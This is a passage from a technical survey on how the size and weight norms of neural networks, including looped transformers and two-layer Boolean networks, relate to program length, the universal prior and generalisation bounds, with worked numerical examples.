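where $O(N)$ stands for a quantity that grows at most in proportion to $N$. For 1,000 nonzero weights, the columns take about 10,000 bits, whereas rows and columns together would take 20,000. Without this saving, the two halves of the proof would differ by a factor of two.

Since $s$ is at least $N$, the inequality also holds with $s$ in place of $N$. Solving for $s$ shows that $s$ is at least about $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$.

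Musat first builds a looped transformer that simulates a universal Turing machine. The transformer's working memory serves as the tape, attention heads read the contents of neighbouring cells, and a fixed set of neurons applies the machine's rules. The number of weights this takes does not depend on the program's length. The program itself must still be stored compactly.

A weight with a fixed number of possible values holds a fixed number of bits, so storing the program in the values would take a number of weights proportional to its length. The construction uses positions instead. One nonzero entry in a row of 1,024 places carries ten bits of information, because it could be in any of the 1,024 places. Similarly, a matrix with $b$ rows and $b$ columns, of which exactly $k$ entries are $\delta$ and the rest are zero, can take $\binom{b^2}{k}$ different forms. The choice of one form encodes

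$$\log_2\binom{b^2}{k} \ge k\log_2\frac{b^2}{k}$$

bits. If the matrix is large and sparse enough, each nonzero entry holds nearly $\log_2 n$ bits of an $n$-bit program, and about $n/\log_2 n$ entries are enough.

The network must also read its own matrix. It does this with two pointers, each a set of $b$ neurons of which exactly one is active. The column pointer moves one place on every pass through the loop. When it returns to the start, the row pointer moves down by one. Let $c$ be the column pointer, $r$ the row pointer and $W$ the stored matrix. Reading neuron $i$ computes

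$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((Wc)_i + \delta r_i - \delta\big)$$

If column $j$ is active, $(Wc)_i$ is the entry $W_{ij}$. In the active row, $r_i=1$, so the last two terms cancel and the neuron outputs $W_{ij}$. In every other row, the sum is either $-\delta$ or 0, and the neuron outputs zero. The reader needs at most $11b+10$ nonzero weights besides the $k$ stored entries. It writes the entries into working memory one at a time. The simulated Turing machine then decodes them and runs the recovered program.

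A feedforward network could not use the same reader, because each entry takes a separate pass. So the loop is needed for storage as well as for running arbitrary programs.

All the stored entries have size $\delta$, so the leading term is the same for every $p$. The proof gives the number of nonzero weights the same limit as the norm. So in a looped architecture, counting the connections of the smallest network amounts to measuring program length, apart from the logarithm.

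*Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* gives a looser result for a wider class of networks. It allows floating-point numbers, unlimited running time and any arrangement of neurons, and compares the size of a network with the size of an equivalent set of logical rules for updating bits. The two sizes are polynomially related, so one could be, for example, the square of the other, whereas Musat's theorem fixes even the constant in front of the leading term.

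### Storing a million bits

We can infer little from the limit about programs of ordinary size. For a string of $n$ bits, Musat sets the width $b$ of the matrix to $n/(\log_2 n)^2$ and the number $k$ of nonzero entries to $n/\log_2(b^2/n)$, rounding both up. For a million bits, $\log_2 n$ is about 19.93, so $b$ is 2,518. The matrix then has about 6.34 million entries, or 6.34 per bit of the string. Since $\log_2 6.34$ is about 2.66, $k$ is roughly 375,300.

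The limiting formula $n/\log_2 n$ gives about 50,200, so the construction uses 7.5 times as many entries. The reader adds up to 27,708 weights. The network also needs 6.34 million passes through the loop just to read the matrix.

The construction guarantees about $\log_2 n - 4\log_2\log_2 n$ bits for each nonzero entry, compared with $\log_2 n$ in the limiting formula. The ratio of the two rates approaches 1 very slowly. At a million bits, the second term cancels 17.3 of the 19.9 bits, and the guaranteed rate reaches half the limiting rate only at about 13 trillion bits, or 1.6 terabytes.

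These figures describe one construction and are not a lower bound on the size of the network. Musat chose $b$ and $k$ to make the proof simple. A matrix with 375,300 nonzero entries in 6.34 million places can encode more than two million bits, and at the same width, about 146,000 nonzero entries would be enough for a million bits. A wider matrix would need fewer nonzero entries, but it would also need a larger reader, which would offset part of the saving.

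The other half of the proof gives a rough lower bound. If $K(f)$ is a million bits and we ignore the $O(N)$ term, the network needs at least about 62,700 nonzero weights. Including that term lowers the figure by an unspecified amount. The smallest network lies somewhere between the two bounds, and nobody has a general method for finding it, since knowing the minimum norm would give the approximate size of $K(f)$.

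### Generalisation and compression

A network with a short description has less room to memorise its training set. The first half of the proof converts a norm into a description length, and Musat uses this to bound the error on new data. Suppose that a loss between 0 and 1 measures each mistake, and that the $m$ training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new cases. Let $\hat R$ be the average loss on the training examples and $R$ the expected loss on new ones. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, every looped transformer of the kind described that halts on all inputs satisfies

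$$R < \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{s\log_2 s + Cs - \ln \epsilon}{m}}$$

for some constant $C$ that does not depend on the data. If the network fits all the training examples, its error rate is below the fraction under the root, without the square root.

For example, suppose the allowed weights are −1, 0 and 1, so that $s$ is the number of nonzero weights. If a network with 1,000 nonzero weights fits a million examples, $s\log_2 s$ is about 10,000. The main term then limits the error rate to about 1 per cent, and the middle term adds 0.1 percentage points for each unit of $C$. Zero weights do not enter the bound, so it would be the same whether the network had a thousand possible connections or a billion.

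The bound is useless for weights much larger than $\delta$. With $p=2$ and $\delta=1/1024$, a weight of 0.5 is $512\delta$ and adds $512^2$, or 262,144, to $s$. With a thousand such weights, the bound would need billions of training examples to rule anything out, although listing the weights directly would take only tens of thousands of bits. The norm is therefore a poor estimate of the description length of any one network with finely graded weights. It matches program length only at the minimum, where nearly all of the norm comes from weights of size $\delta$.

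A second result connects weight penalties with two-part codes. Let $\ell(f)$ be the number of bits needed to encode the training data given $f$, and let

$$C(f) = \ell(f) + K(f)$$

be the total length of the two-part code. The best function under this code has a total length of $B$ bits. Now replace $K(f)$ with a penalty on the smallest norm that computes $f$, and choose the strength of the penalty so that each unit of $s$ costs about $\log_2 B$ bits. Musat proves that the function with the lowest penalised loss has a total code length $C(f)$ whose ratio to $B$ approaches 1 as the best function becomes more complex.

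The reason is that the penalty cancels the logarithm in the main theorem. A function's smallest $s$ is about $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$, so its penalty is about

$$K(f)\,\frac{\log_2 B}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

For functions whose complexity is between $B/\log_2 B$ and $2B$, the two logarithms are nearly equal and the penalty is close to $K(f)$. For simpler functions, both the penalty and $K(f)$ are negligible compared with $B$. A function more complex than $2B$ can't have the best total, because its penalty alone would exceed that total.

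If $B$ is a million bits, the penalty for each nonzero weight of size $\delta$ should be about 20 bits, roughly the number needed to write down the weight's position. The correct penalty depends on $B$, which is uncomputable, but only through its logarithm. An estimate of $B$ that is wrong by a factor of two therefore changes the penalty per weight by only one bit.

The result is weaker than it may appear, because it limits only the ratio of the code lengths, not their difference. If the best function's total code is a million bits long, a code 1 per cent longer has 10,000 extra bits. With a prior of $2^{-K(f)}$, the function with the longer code is $2^{10{,}000}$ times less probable given the data. Minimising the penalised loss could therefore select a function whose code length is nearly optimal but which is far less probable than the best one.

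Both the equivalence and the compression result require a global optimum, meaning the smallest norm or the lowest penalised loss among all architectures and all weights. Weight decay in an ordinary training run only pushes the weights of one architecture towards a smaller norm, and the theorem does not imply that gradient descent gets near the minimum. Musat acknowledges this and reports that random weights do not appear to reproduce the universal prior in these networks.

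The restriction to looped networks is just as important, because most networks in use have a fixed number of layers, and their smallest norm may be far larger than $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$. The finite alphabet covers text and any other data stored as bits, but not functions of real numbers, for which Musat refers to a theorem by Jacot on circuit size. Musat's paper is a preprint, and Musat discloses using language models extensively to help with the proofs, subject to careful human checking.

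### Two-layer networks and logical formulas

For one small class of networks without loops, the relation between weights and description length is exact. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, match two-layer networks with formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is an OR of clauses, and each clause is an AND of literals. A literal is an input bit or its negation. The exclusive or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, for example, is

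$$(x_1 \land \lnot x_2) \lor (\lnot x_1 \land x_2)$$

with two clauses and four literals.

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, gives the construction and the proof. Each neuron in the first layer represents one clause. Its weight from an input is 1 if the clause contains that bit, −1 if it contains the bit's negation, and 0 if it contains neither. Its offset is 1 minus the number of weights equal to 1. The neuron's sum on any input then works out to

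$$1 - (\text{number of false literals in the clause})$$

After the ReLU, the neuron outputs 1 if every literal is true and 0 otherwise. The second layer outputs 1 if at least one of these neurons is active, which makes it an OR. An optional sign flips the output, so a network can also represent the negation of a DNF formula.

For the exclusive or, the two first-layer neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. Their four nonzero weights are the four literals of the formula.

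Networks of this kind correspond one-to-one with formulas, apart from the order of the neurons. The smallest number of nonzero first-layer weights needed to compute $f$ is therefore the number of literals in the shortest formula for $f$, which Mingard calls the DNF complexity, $K_{\mathrm{DNF}}(f)$. All nonzero weights have size 1, so this is also the smallest first-layer norm for every $p$. The equality holds for every function, and not only in a limit as in the theorem for looped networks.

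A short formula implies a short program. With seven inputs, each literal takes five bits: three to name the input, one to show whether it is negated, and one to show whether the clause ends there. A formula with $L$ literals therefore takes about $5L$ bits to describe.

The converse fails, most clearly for parity. If a clause leaves out an input, flipping that input cannot change whether the clause is true, but it always changes the parity. Every clause must therefore contain all $n$ inputs, which makes it true for exactly one string of bits. Half of the $2^n$ strings have an odd number of ones, so the formula needs $2^{n-1}$ clauses of $n$ literals each, which is the maximum DNF complexity for a function of $n$ bits.

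Mingard also considers the number of clauses (active neurons in the first layer) and the total number of nonzero weights in both layers. For functions of seven bits, the smallest values are as follows.

| Function | Neurons | First-layer weights | Weights in both layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The first bit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND of all seven bits | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Parity of all seven bits | 64 | 448 | 512 |

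The neuron count does not distinguish the first bit from the AND of all seven. The weight counts distinguish them, but give parity a score far above 128, the number of bits in its complete table of values. At five bits per literal, the shortest formula for parity would take 2,240 bits. Typical functions have a similar problem when $n$ is large, because the number of literals they need grows faster than the $2^n$ bits of the table. Mingard suggests multiplying the literal count by $(\log n)/n$ to correct for this growth. That puts typical functions on the right scale, but parity still ranks as more complex than any of them.

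Parity needs so many connections because the network has only two layers. A deeper feedforward network can compute the parity of seven bits with a chain of six exclusive-or blocks, which has 42 nonzero numbers, while the two-layer network has 448 weights in its first layer. For twenty bits, the chain needs 133 nonzero numbers and the two-layer network needs more than ten million. Connection counts can therefore be compared between functions only if the architecture stays the same, much as program length depends on the reference machine.

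A formula can also be long despite a simple regularity in the function's outputs, if that regularity does not follow the bit positions. Suppose the outputs, listed for all inputs in counting order, repeat 0100. The function is then 1 exactly when the second-to-last bit is 0 and the last bit is 1, which takes two literals for any number of input bits. If the outputs repeat 01001 instead, a program that prints them is hardly any longer, but the formula grows with the number of input bits, because blocks of five do not line up with the values of any fixed group of bits.

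The two-layer model also has practical limits. It needs $2^{n-1}$ neurons in the first layer to represent every function of $n$ bits, which is more than $10^{14}$ for 50 inputs. Finding the shortest formula is NP-hard. The offsets depend on the weights in a fixed way, whereas ordinary training adjusts offsets and weights separately.

Even a learner that always found the smallest norm could generalise badly. In Mingard's example, a learner is trained on four-bit parity using the first eight of the sixteen inputs in counting order, all of which start with 0. The parity of the last three bits fits these examples with 12 literals, while the parity of all four needs 32. The learner chooses the smaller formula and gets all eight remaining inputs wrong, because they start with 1. If it trains on only the first four inputs, the smallest formula is the parity of the last two bits, which is right on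 a third of the remaining inputs. In training runs on seven-bit parity, Mingard likewise found that test accuracy fell as the training set grew.

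## Symmetry and reuse of subroutines

### Reusing a value and reusing a subroutine

A part-by-part description of parity is long because it includes every copy of the exclusive-or block. A direct count of parts accounts for reuse when a circuit uses one result twice, but not when it performs the same operation on different inputs.

A full adder shows how a circuit uses one result twice. It adds one column of two binary numbers: the bits $a$ and $b$, and the carry $c$ from the column to the right. With $\oplus$ for exclusive or, it computes

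$$p = a\oplus b,\qquad \text{sum} = p\oplus c,\qquad \text{carry} = (a\land b)\lor(p\land c)$$

This takes five gates. One gate computes $p$, and two wires pass it on for use in both outputs. Separate formulas for the sum and the carry would take six gates in total because they would compute $p$ twice, so the gate count already includes the saving from reuse.

Borzigin (2016), in *Can we speed up (approximated) Solomonoff Induction with Dynamic Programming?*, gives the discrete Fourier transform as an example of such savings. The transform breaks a list of $N$ numbers down into waves. Computing one output takes about $N$ operations, but computing all $N$ together takes only about $N\log N$, because they share intermediate values. For $N=1024$, that is roughly 10,000 operations instead of a million. Borzigin suggests that a search through programs could likewise exploit the steps that different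 programs share. This would speed up the search without making any program shorter.

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers needs 64 full adders, one for each column. They all perform the same operation, but on different bits, so one adder's result can't replace another's. The circuit therefore has to contain 64 separate copies of the adder, or 320 gates.

To list the gates one by one, we need two bits for each gate's type (AND, OR or exclusive or) and nine bits for the source of each of its two inputs. Nine bits are enough to pick one of the 449 possible sources, which are the 128 input bits, a constant zero for the first carry, and the 320 gates. That makes 20 bits per gate and 6,400 bits for the adder.

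If the code has a "repeat" instruction, we only have to describe one unit. Its gates can take their inputs from eight sources, the three incoming bits and the five gates, so naming a source takes three bits, describing a gate takes eight, and describing the unit takes 40. Specifying 64 repetitions takes seven more. The whole adder takes about 50 bits, plus a constant for the wiring rule that unit $i$ reads bit $i$ of both numbers and the carry from unit $i-1$. For 128-bit numbers, the list of gates grows to 14,080 bits, while the description with repetition grows by one bit.

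The saving depends on regular wiring as well as identical units. If the input wires for both numbers were scrambled in the same way, the adder would still consist of 64 identical units, but specifying the order of the wires would usually take another 296 bits, since there are $64!$ possible orders.

Weight sharing in neural networks serves the same purpose as the repeat instruction. A looped network applies the same weights repeatedly over time, and a convolutional network applies the same weights at many places, such as every position in an image. If each output of a convolutional layer depends on the input at its own position and the two neighbouring inputs, the layer has three weights and an offset, however long the input is. It copies a string when the weights are 0, 1 and 0 and the offset is zero. A fully connected layer for 1,000 bits, by contrast, has a million weights.

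Sharing also reduces the amount of data needed, because every bit of every example is evidence about the same four numbers. A fully connected layer trained only on odd numbers can learn to always output 1 in the last place, because it has a separate offset there. The convolutional layer has only one offset for all places, and the other 999 bits show that it should be zero.

### Symmetric functions have shorter tables

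A function of seven bits normally needs a table of 128 entries. If it ignores the order of the bits, its value depends only on how many of them are 1, from zero to seven, so eight entries are enough. For parity the entries are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and for majority they are four zeros followed by four ones.

Suppose a code for functions of seven bits uses its first bit to indicate whether a function is symmetric, meaning that its output doesn't depend on the order of its input bits. A symmetric function then takes nine bits and any other function takes 129. Parity is symmetric, so it takes nine bits, although its shortest two-level formula in Mingard's model needs 448 literals. Only 256 of the $2^{128}$ functions are symmetric, so a function chosen at random is symmetric with probability $2^{-120}$. The code makes the descriptions of these few functions much shorter and all the others one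 bit longer.

Other symmetries work the same way. Each sorts the inputs into groups whose members must all have the same output, so the table needs one entry per group. A function of seven bits has 20 groups if moving the last bit to the front never changes its output, and 64 if flipping all the bits at once never does.

Some advocates of deep networks think that symmetry explains their success. They argue that the real world is full of complex symmetries, which give an advantage to circuits that share subcomputations, while Solomonoff's method wastes computation by running every program separately. For example, twenty feature detectors, each either included or left out, give about a million different models. Running every model separately would take about ten million detector runs, but a network can run each detector once and combine the results.

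This argument is mainly about running time, which the universal prior ignores. The prior rewards reuse within a program, because a program that calls a subroutine many times contains it only once, but it doesn't reward different programs for sharing steps. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer networks in practice, but it doesn't show that they measure simplicity as Solomonoff's prior does.

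Evidence for a link between symmetry and description length is better in the study of physical structures. *Self-assembly, modularity and physical complexity* (2009) measures the complexity of a connected structure by the size of the instruction set from which it can assemble itself. Symmetry and modularity make this set much smaller, and the paper suggests both are common in living things partly because evolution finds smaller sets more easily.

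*Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) accepts a similar explanation for the symmetry of petals and large biological molecules, namely that random processes favour simple outputs. It adds that some simple outputs still have a low probability. The explanation holds because the bias towards simplicity remains overall, but a method that forecasts time series by giving every simple continuation a high probability will overrate many of them.

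### A code for networks that repeat

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, define a description length for feedforward networks that takes repetition into account. They start with a small programming language for non-negative integers, which has assignments, addition, subtraction, multiplication by a constant, comparisons, simple if-statements and for-loops. They then show how to translate any program in this language into a ReLU network.

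Each variable becomes a neuron, and each statement other than a loop becomes one or two layers. To test whether a whole number $x$ equals zero, for instance, the network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

which is 1 if $x=0$ and 0 for every other whole number.

A feedforward network can't loop, so the translation writes out the body of each loop $B+1$ times, where $B$ is an upper bound on the variables' values. Each copy first tests whether the counter has passed its endpoint. If it has, the network discards that copy's result and restores the old values. The copies can therefore be identical, even though different inputs need different numbers of iterations.

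The code for describing a network has ten symbols: the digits 0 and 1, a minus sign, a comma, two brackets, a star for repetition, a symbol for an input, and two symbols that introduce a weight matrix or a list of offsets. A star and a binary number after a pair of brackets mean that the contents occur that many times. Writing out a thousand weights of 1 takes 2,000 symbols, but `(1,)*1111101000` takes only 15. The notation saves nothing on short runs such as four ones, which take eight symbols either way.

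The description length of a network is the length of the shortest string of symbols that describes it exactly. For a program with $L$ statements and $V$ variables, Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that the translated network has a description length of at most

$$c\,L^3V^2\log_2 B$$

for some constant $c$. The network is at most $4LV$ neurons wide, so each weight matrix has at most about $16L^2V^2$ entries, and each entry takes on the order of $\log_2 B$ symbols. There are at most $8L$ different layers to describe, however often each of them occurs. Multiplying these figures gives the bound. The number of repetitions adds only the digits needed to write it down.

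The bound is probably loose, because most entries in the matrices are zero and the proof counts every entry toward the description length. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect that one could reduce the powers of $L$ and $V$, and they show that some programs need a description length at least proportional to $L\log_2 B$.

A code with few symbols also has few short strings. With ten symbols, there are fewer than $1.2\times10^K$ strings of length up to $K$, so no more than that many networks have a description length of at most $K$. Chatterjee and Sudijono write this count as $e^{cK}$. They use it to prove that the network with the shortest description generalises if it fits all the training examples and a short program generated them.

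A network that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the inputs fits $n$ random examples with a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $n$ is large compared with the description length, this is so small that probably no badly wrong network in the whole set fits the examples. The translated program is in the set, and the network with the shortest description must be in it too. On average over random training sets, the probability that this network gets a new case wrong is at most

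$$\frac{C\,L^3V^2\ln B}{n}$$

for a constant $C$.

The main example is testing whether a number is prime. The program multiplies every pair of numbers from 2 up to the input and checks whether any product equals it. It has 11 statements and 9 variables, and for inputs up to $N$ its values stay below about $N^2$. With $L$ and $V$ fixed, the error rate is at most a constant times $(\ln N)/n$.

About one in $\ln N$ numbers up to $N$ is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" has an error rate of about $1/\ln N$. To guarantee a lower error rate, $n$ must be much larger than $(\ln N)^2$. This grows very slowly with $N$, but the constant is large, since $L^3V^2$ alone is 107,811. Even if $C$ were 1, guaranteeing an error rate of 1 per cent for numbers up to a billion would take about 450 million examples, nearly half of the range. For numbers of up to 100 digits, also with $C = 1$,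 about 11 billion examples would be enough to guarantee a lower error rate than always answering "not prime", and these would be a negligible share of the range.

The network would be extremely large. The program has three nested loops (one for each factor and one to multiply them by repeated addition), and the translation repeats each of them $B+1$ times. Even for inputs up to 1,000, $B$ is a million, so the innermost block occurs about $10^{18}$ times. If complexity were measured by a direct count, this network would be among the most complex ever proposed, although its description is short.

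The theorem gives no way to find the network with the shortest description other than trying all of them, and it does not cover networks trained by gradient descent. That network also need not contain the program that generated the data. If the training examples include no primes, the shortest description that fits them is of a network that always outputs zero. The language also has no arrays or unbounded loops, and the number of variables can't grow with the input, so many short programs have no counterpart in it.

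### A transformer that runs a program

Shaw and colleagues cover all programs by constructing a transformer whose weights contain an interpreter. Let $z$ be a program for a universal Turing machine, $|z|$ its length in bits, $R_t$ the maximum number of steps it may take, and $R_s$ the maximum number of tape cells it may use. The transformer adds $R_s$ positions before its input to serve as tape. One weight at each of the first $|z|$ positions stores a bit of the program as 1 or −1. The interpreter's weights do not depend on $z$.

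Each layer carries out one step of the Turing machine. Attention heads track the position of the machine's reading head and fetch the symbol under it, and the fully connected part of the layer applies the machine's rules. A run of $R_t$ steps takes $R_t$ layers, plus two more to convert the result into the network's output. Because the machine's rules never change, all the layers can share the same weights.

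Shaw and colleagues then give the weights that encode $z$ a prior probability of $2^{-|z|}$, and all other weights zero. Within the limits on time and space, the shortest two-part code is now exactly as long with networks as with programs. As the limits rise, the length falls to that of a universal two-part code, up to a constant. They call a family of codes with this property asymptotically optimal.

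This first theorem shows that suitable priors exist, but the prior it uses is artificial, because it rules out every network that wasn't built from a program. A second theorem uses a more natural prior, a mixture of bell curves fitted to groups of weights. Instead of exact weights, Alice sends Bob a distribution over weights, and she needs bits only where it differs from the prior. The positions after the end of the program, like the unread coin flips on Solomonoff's input tape, can have any value without affecting the result, so she leaves their distribution equal to the prior and uses no bits on them.

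Each position that holds part of the program takes one bit to specify if the prior has two narrow peaks, at −1 and 1. With a single bell curve it would take more, because values far enough from zero to be read reliably are improbable.

The proof relies on two kinds of sharing. The layers share their weights, so the description does not grow with the number of steps. The positions share one prior for each type of weight, so the description of the prior does not grow with the size of the tape.

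Shaw and colleagues also show how a simpler two-part code changes as they remove its features one after another. The full code limits the weights to a few values (quantisation), transmits only the positions the program occupies, and shares weights between layers. The last column below is a worked example with a program of 1,000 bits, a million tape cells and a million steps. It assumes 16 bits for each unquantised weight and, for the last row only, 10,000 bits for each layer's copy of the interpreter.

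| Quantised weights | Only occupied positions sent | Layers share weights | Bound on description length | Example, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | $\lvert z\rvert+\log R_s$ | 1,020 |
| No | Yes | Yes | $O(\lvert z\rvert)+\log R_s$ | 16,020 |
| No | No | Yes | $O(R_s)$ | 16 million |
| No | No | No | $O(R_s)+O(R_t)$ | 10 billion |

The bounds omit a constant for the interpreter. In the first row, the bound exceeds the program's length only by $\log R_s$, the number of bits needed to indicate where the program ends. In the third row, a short program takes as many bits as the longest one that fits on the tape. Without sharing between layers, a program also takes more bits the longer it is allowed to run, even if every step applies the same rules.

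The bound also depends on where the network stores the program. If the program is in the fully connected layers instead of the extra positions, the number of weights grows with the square of the program's length, and the bound becomes $O(|z|^2)+\log R_s$. Writing each matrix as the product of two thin ones, a common way to compress large matrices, doesn't help here because the thin matrices would have to widen in proportion to the program's length. The matrices are highly regular, so a shorter code may exist. Musat's looped network also stores its program in a matrix, but avoids the problem because only its nonzero weights are counted.

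Language models that write one token at a time already use the same weights for every token. If such a model carried out one step of a program per token, it could run the program for longer without sharing weights between layers. Shaw and colleagues expect their results could extend to these models, but have not proved it.

For each function, an asymptotically optimal code needs to give a short description to only one setting of the weights. Other settings that compute the same function can have arbitrarily long descriptions. The code may therefore be a poor way to compare networks that weren't trained to have short descriptions, because a network could compute a simple function and still have a long description. Training would have to optimize for short descriptions directly. In the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues, standard training from random weights did not find a short solution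 that they had built by hand.

### Where symmetry and program length come apart

Pseudorandom sequences have short programs but no visible symmetry. A generator such as xorshift repeatedly scrambles a stored number with shifts and exclusive-ors. With a 32-bit starting value, a program of a few hundred bits can produce a million bits in which a search for repeated passages finds nothing useful. A network with a million 16-bit weights taken from such a generator also has a very short program, but listing its weights takes 16 million bits, and the repeat instruction saves almost nothing.

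But the process that generates the sequence repeats the same scrambling step, so a looped network could store that step once. How well symmetry indicates program length therefore depends on whether one looks for it in the output or in the process.

A symmetric object can also be complex if the part that repeats is complex. Repeating 1,000 random bits 1,000 times produces a regular string of a million bits, but its program has to contain the original 1,000 bits. A string of 300,000 zeros followed by 700,000 ones has no repeating block and no mirror symmetry, yet its program is far shorter. Similarly, "return the first bit" is one of the simplest functions of seven bits, even though its output depends on the order of the bits.

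*Symmetry and Algorithmic Complexity of Polyominoes and Polyhedral Graphs* (2018) reaches similar conclusions about shapes, including figures made of joined squares. It finds that symmetry and complexity are connected, but argues that a measure of structural complexity must not be based on symmetry in the classical sense.

*Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles* (2018) studies patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The most symmetric patterns were the least random by Shannon entropy, a statistical measure of disorder, but file compression and an estimate based on small Turing machines both suggested that highly symmetric patterns can be fairly complex. Vitányi criticises that kind of estimate for short strings, so the agreement with file compression matters. The example of the repeated random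 block is stronger evidence because it follows from a counting argument.

Most symmetries outside mathematics are only approximate, and each exception lengthens the description. Suppose a function of seven bits ignores the order of its bits except on three inputs. We can describe it in 36 bits, with eight for the short table, seven for the number of exceptions, and seven to identify each exception. With sixteen exceptions the total is 127 bits, and with any more, the full table of 128 entries is shorter.

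Chatterjee and Sudijono prove a comparable result for networks. Appending a few layers per input corrects a network's output on certain inputs. For a function of one number, each correction adds symbols to the network's description in proportion to the logarithm of the largest value involved. They use this to study training data in which a fraction $\rho$ of the labels is wrong. The network with the shortest description must fit the wrong labels too, and the bound on its error rate for new cases grows in proportion to $\rho$.

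The network therefore doesn't lose everything it learned from the correct labels, but the guarantee is useful only when very few labels are wrong. For primes up to a billion, even if the unspecified constant in the bound were 1, the guarantee would become weaker than the error rate of always answering "not prime" before about three labels in 10,000 were wrong. If a short program generated the errors, a network could reproduce all of them with a fixed number of extra symbols. Chatterjee and Sudijono point out that the guarantee would then be stronger, though the errors might look just as random.

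Finally, including a repeat instruction is itself a choice about the description language. A string of 1,000 random bits followed by its mirror image contains no long repeated passage, so the ten-symbol code would have to spell out all 2,000 bits. A "reverse" instruction would save almost half of that. But adding an eleventh symbol would increase the length of every symbol from 3.32 to 3.46 bits, making descriptions of functions without mirror symmetry about 4 per cent longer.

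Repeating a passage a fixed number of times is also weaker than an ordinary loop. In the string 01 0011 000111..., each block has one more zero and one more one than the last. A short program can print any number of blocks by increasing a counter. A description that uses the repeat instruction has to state the length of every block separately, so its excess length over the program grows with the number of blocks. An interpreter like the one Shaw and colleagues put into their transformer keeps this excess below a constant for every program that fits within its time and space limits.

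## Priors over weights and the volume they give to simple functions

A description of one network ignores the other weight settings that compute the same function. The universal prior adds up the probabilities of all the programs that produce an output. One can treat weights the same way by setting them at random and measuring how often each function comes up.

### From ignored bits to idle neurons

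A uniform prior over strings of $L$ bits already favours short programs, because a fraction $2^{-|p|}$ of the strings begin with a given self-delimiting program $p$, and the machine ignores the bits after it.

In a network, the weights of an idle neuron play the part of the ignored bits. Take two ReLU neurons, each with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and let every weight be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a neuron's outgoing weight is 0, its incoming weights can take any of $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations without affecting the output. Functions that need fewer neurons therefore get a larger share of the settings:

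| Neurons the function needs | Share of all settings | $-\log_2$ of the share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (the output is always 0) | 1 in 9 | 3.2 bits |
| One | 1 in 266,000 | 18.0 bits |
| Two | 1 in 15.7 billion | 33.9 bits |

The last two rows are for one typical function of each kind. The last column corresponds to program length, because a code matched to this prior would use that many bits to encode the function.

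The analogy is not exact. A self-delimiting program marks its end once, and all later bits can take any value, but a network has to switch off each idle neuron separately. Here that takes $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, bits per neuron, so switching off 1,000 neurons takes about 1,585 bits even if the network always outputs 0.

Width also affects how strong the preference is. In the network with two neurons, the always-zero function has about 29,500 times the share of a function that needs one neuron. With 1,000 neurons, any of them could be the one that function needs. If we count only settings that switch off all the others, the always-zero function's advantage shrinks to a factor of 59.

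### The learning coefficient

When weights are real numbers, the settings that compute a function exactly often have no volume, just as a line has no area. One has to measure the volume of the settings that compute it approximately instead, as singular learning theory does. Pepin Lehalleur (2024), in *Singular learning theory*, describes the theory as Sumio Watanabe's application of singularity theory to Bayesian statistics.

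Let $L(\theta)$ be the expected loss of the setting $\theta$ in excess of the lowest possible loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the share of all settings for which $L(\theta)<\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, this share shrinks as

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. Apart from the logarithmic factor, each halving of $\epsilon$ adds $\lambda$ bits to the code length $-\log_2 V(\epsilon)$.

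For example, compare two losses for a pair of weights between 0 and 1, with $\epsilon = 0.0001$. The loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is below $\epsilon$ only inside a quarter circle of radius 0.01. That is a share of about 0.00008 of the square, or 13.6 bits. The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ is below $\epsilon$ wherever $w_1w_2<0.01$, a region that runs along both axes. Its share is

$$0.01\,(1+\ln 100)\approx 0.056$$

or 4.2 bits. Halving $\epsilon$ adds exactly one bit for $w_1^2+w_2^2$, so $\lambda=1$. For $w_1^2w_2^2$ it adds 0.41 bits, and this figure approaches $\lambda=1/2$ as $\epsilon$ falls further.

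If the loss is smooth, it grows at most with the square of the distance from a perfect setting. The region with loss below $\epsilon$ therefore contains a ball with a radius proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$ for $d$ weights. Idle neurons can bring $\lambda$ far below this limit. Suppose a network has 100 neurons with 11 weights each, and the target function needs only three of them. Fixing the 33 weights of the active neurons and the 97 outgoing weights of the idle ones is enough to keep the loss low. So $\lambda$ is at most $130/2 = 65$, while $d/2$ is 550.

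A commenter in *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error* points out that $\lambda$, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), hardly depends on the prior. Doubling the prior's density around a solution saves one bit at every $\epsilon$ but leaves the exponent unchanged. The factor $2^{-|p|}$ in the universal prior is also fixed, whereas $\lambda$ is a rate, so program length is connected less directly to $\lambda$ than to volume.

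The learning coefficient $\lambda$ also describes the limit of infinitely many examples, whereas a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples can distinguish losses only down to about $1/n$. Dmitry Vaintrob warns in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the resulting error can be enormous for large networks. It can appear even with two weights. Adding $10^{-6}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ raises the learning coefficient from 1/2 to 1, but the volume keeps shrinking roughly as $\sqrt\epsilon$ until $\epsilon$ is about $10^{-12}$, so a learner would need around a trillion examples before the new value mattered.

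### A bound on prediction error

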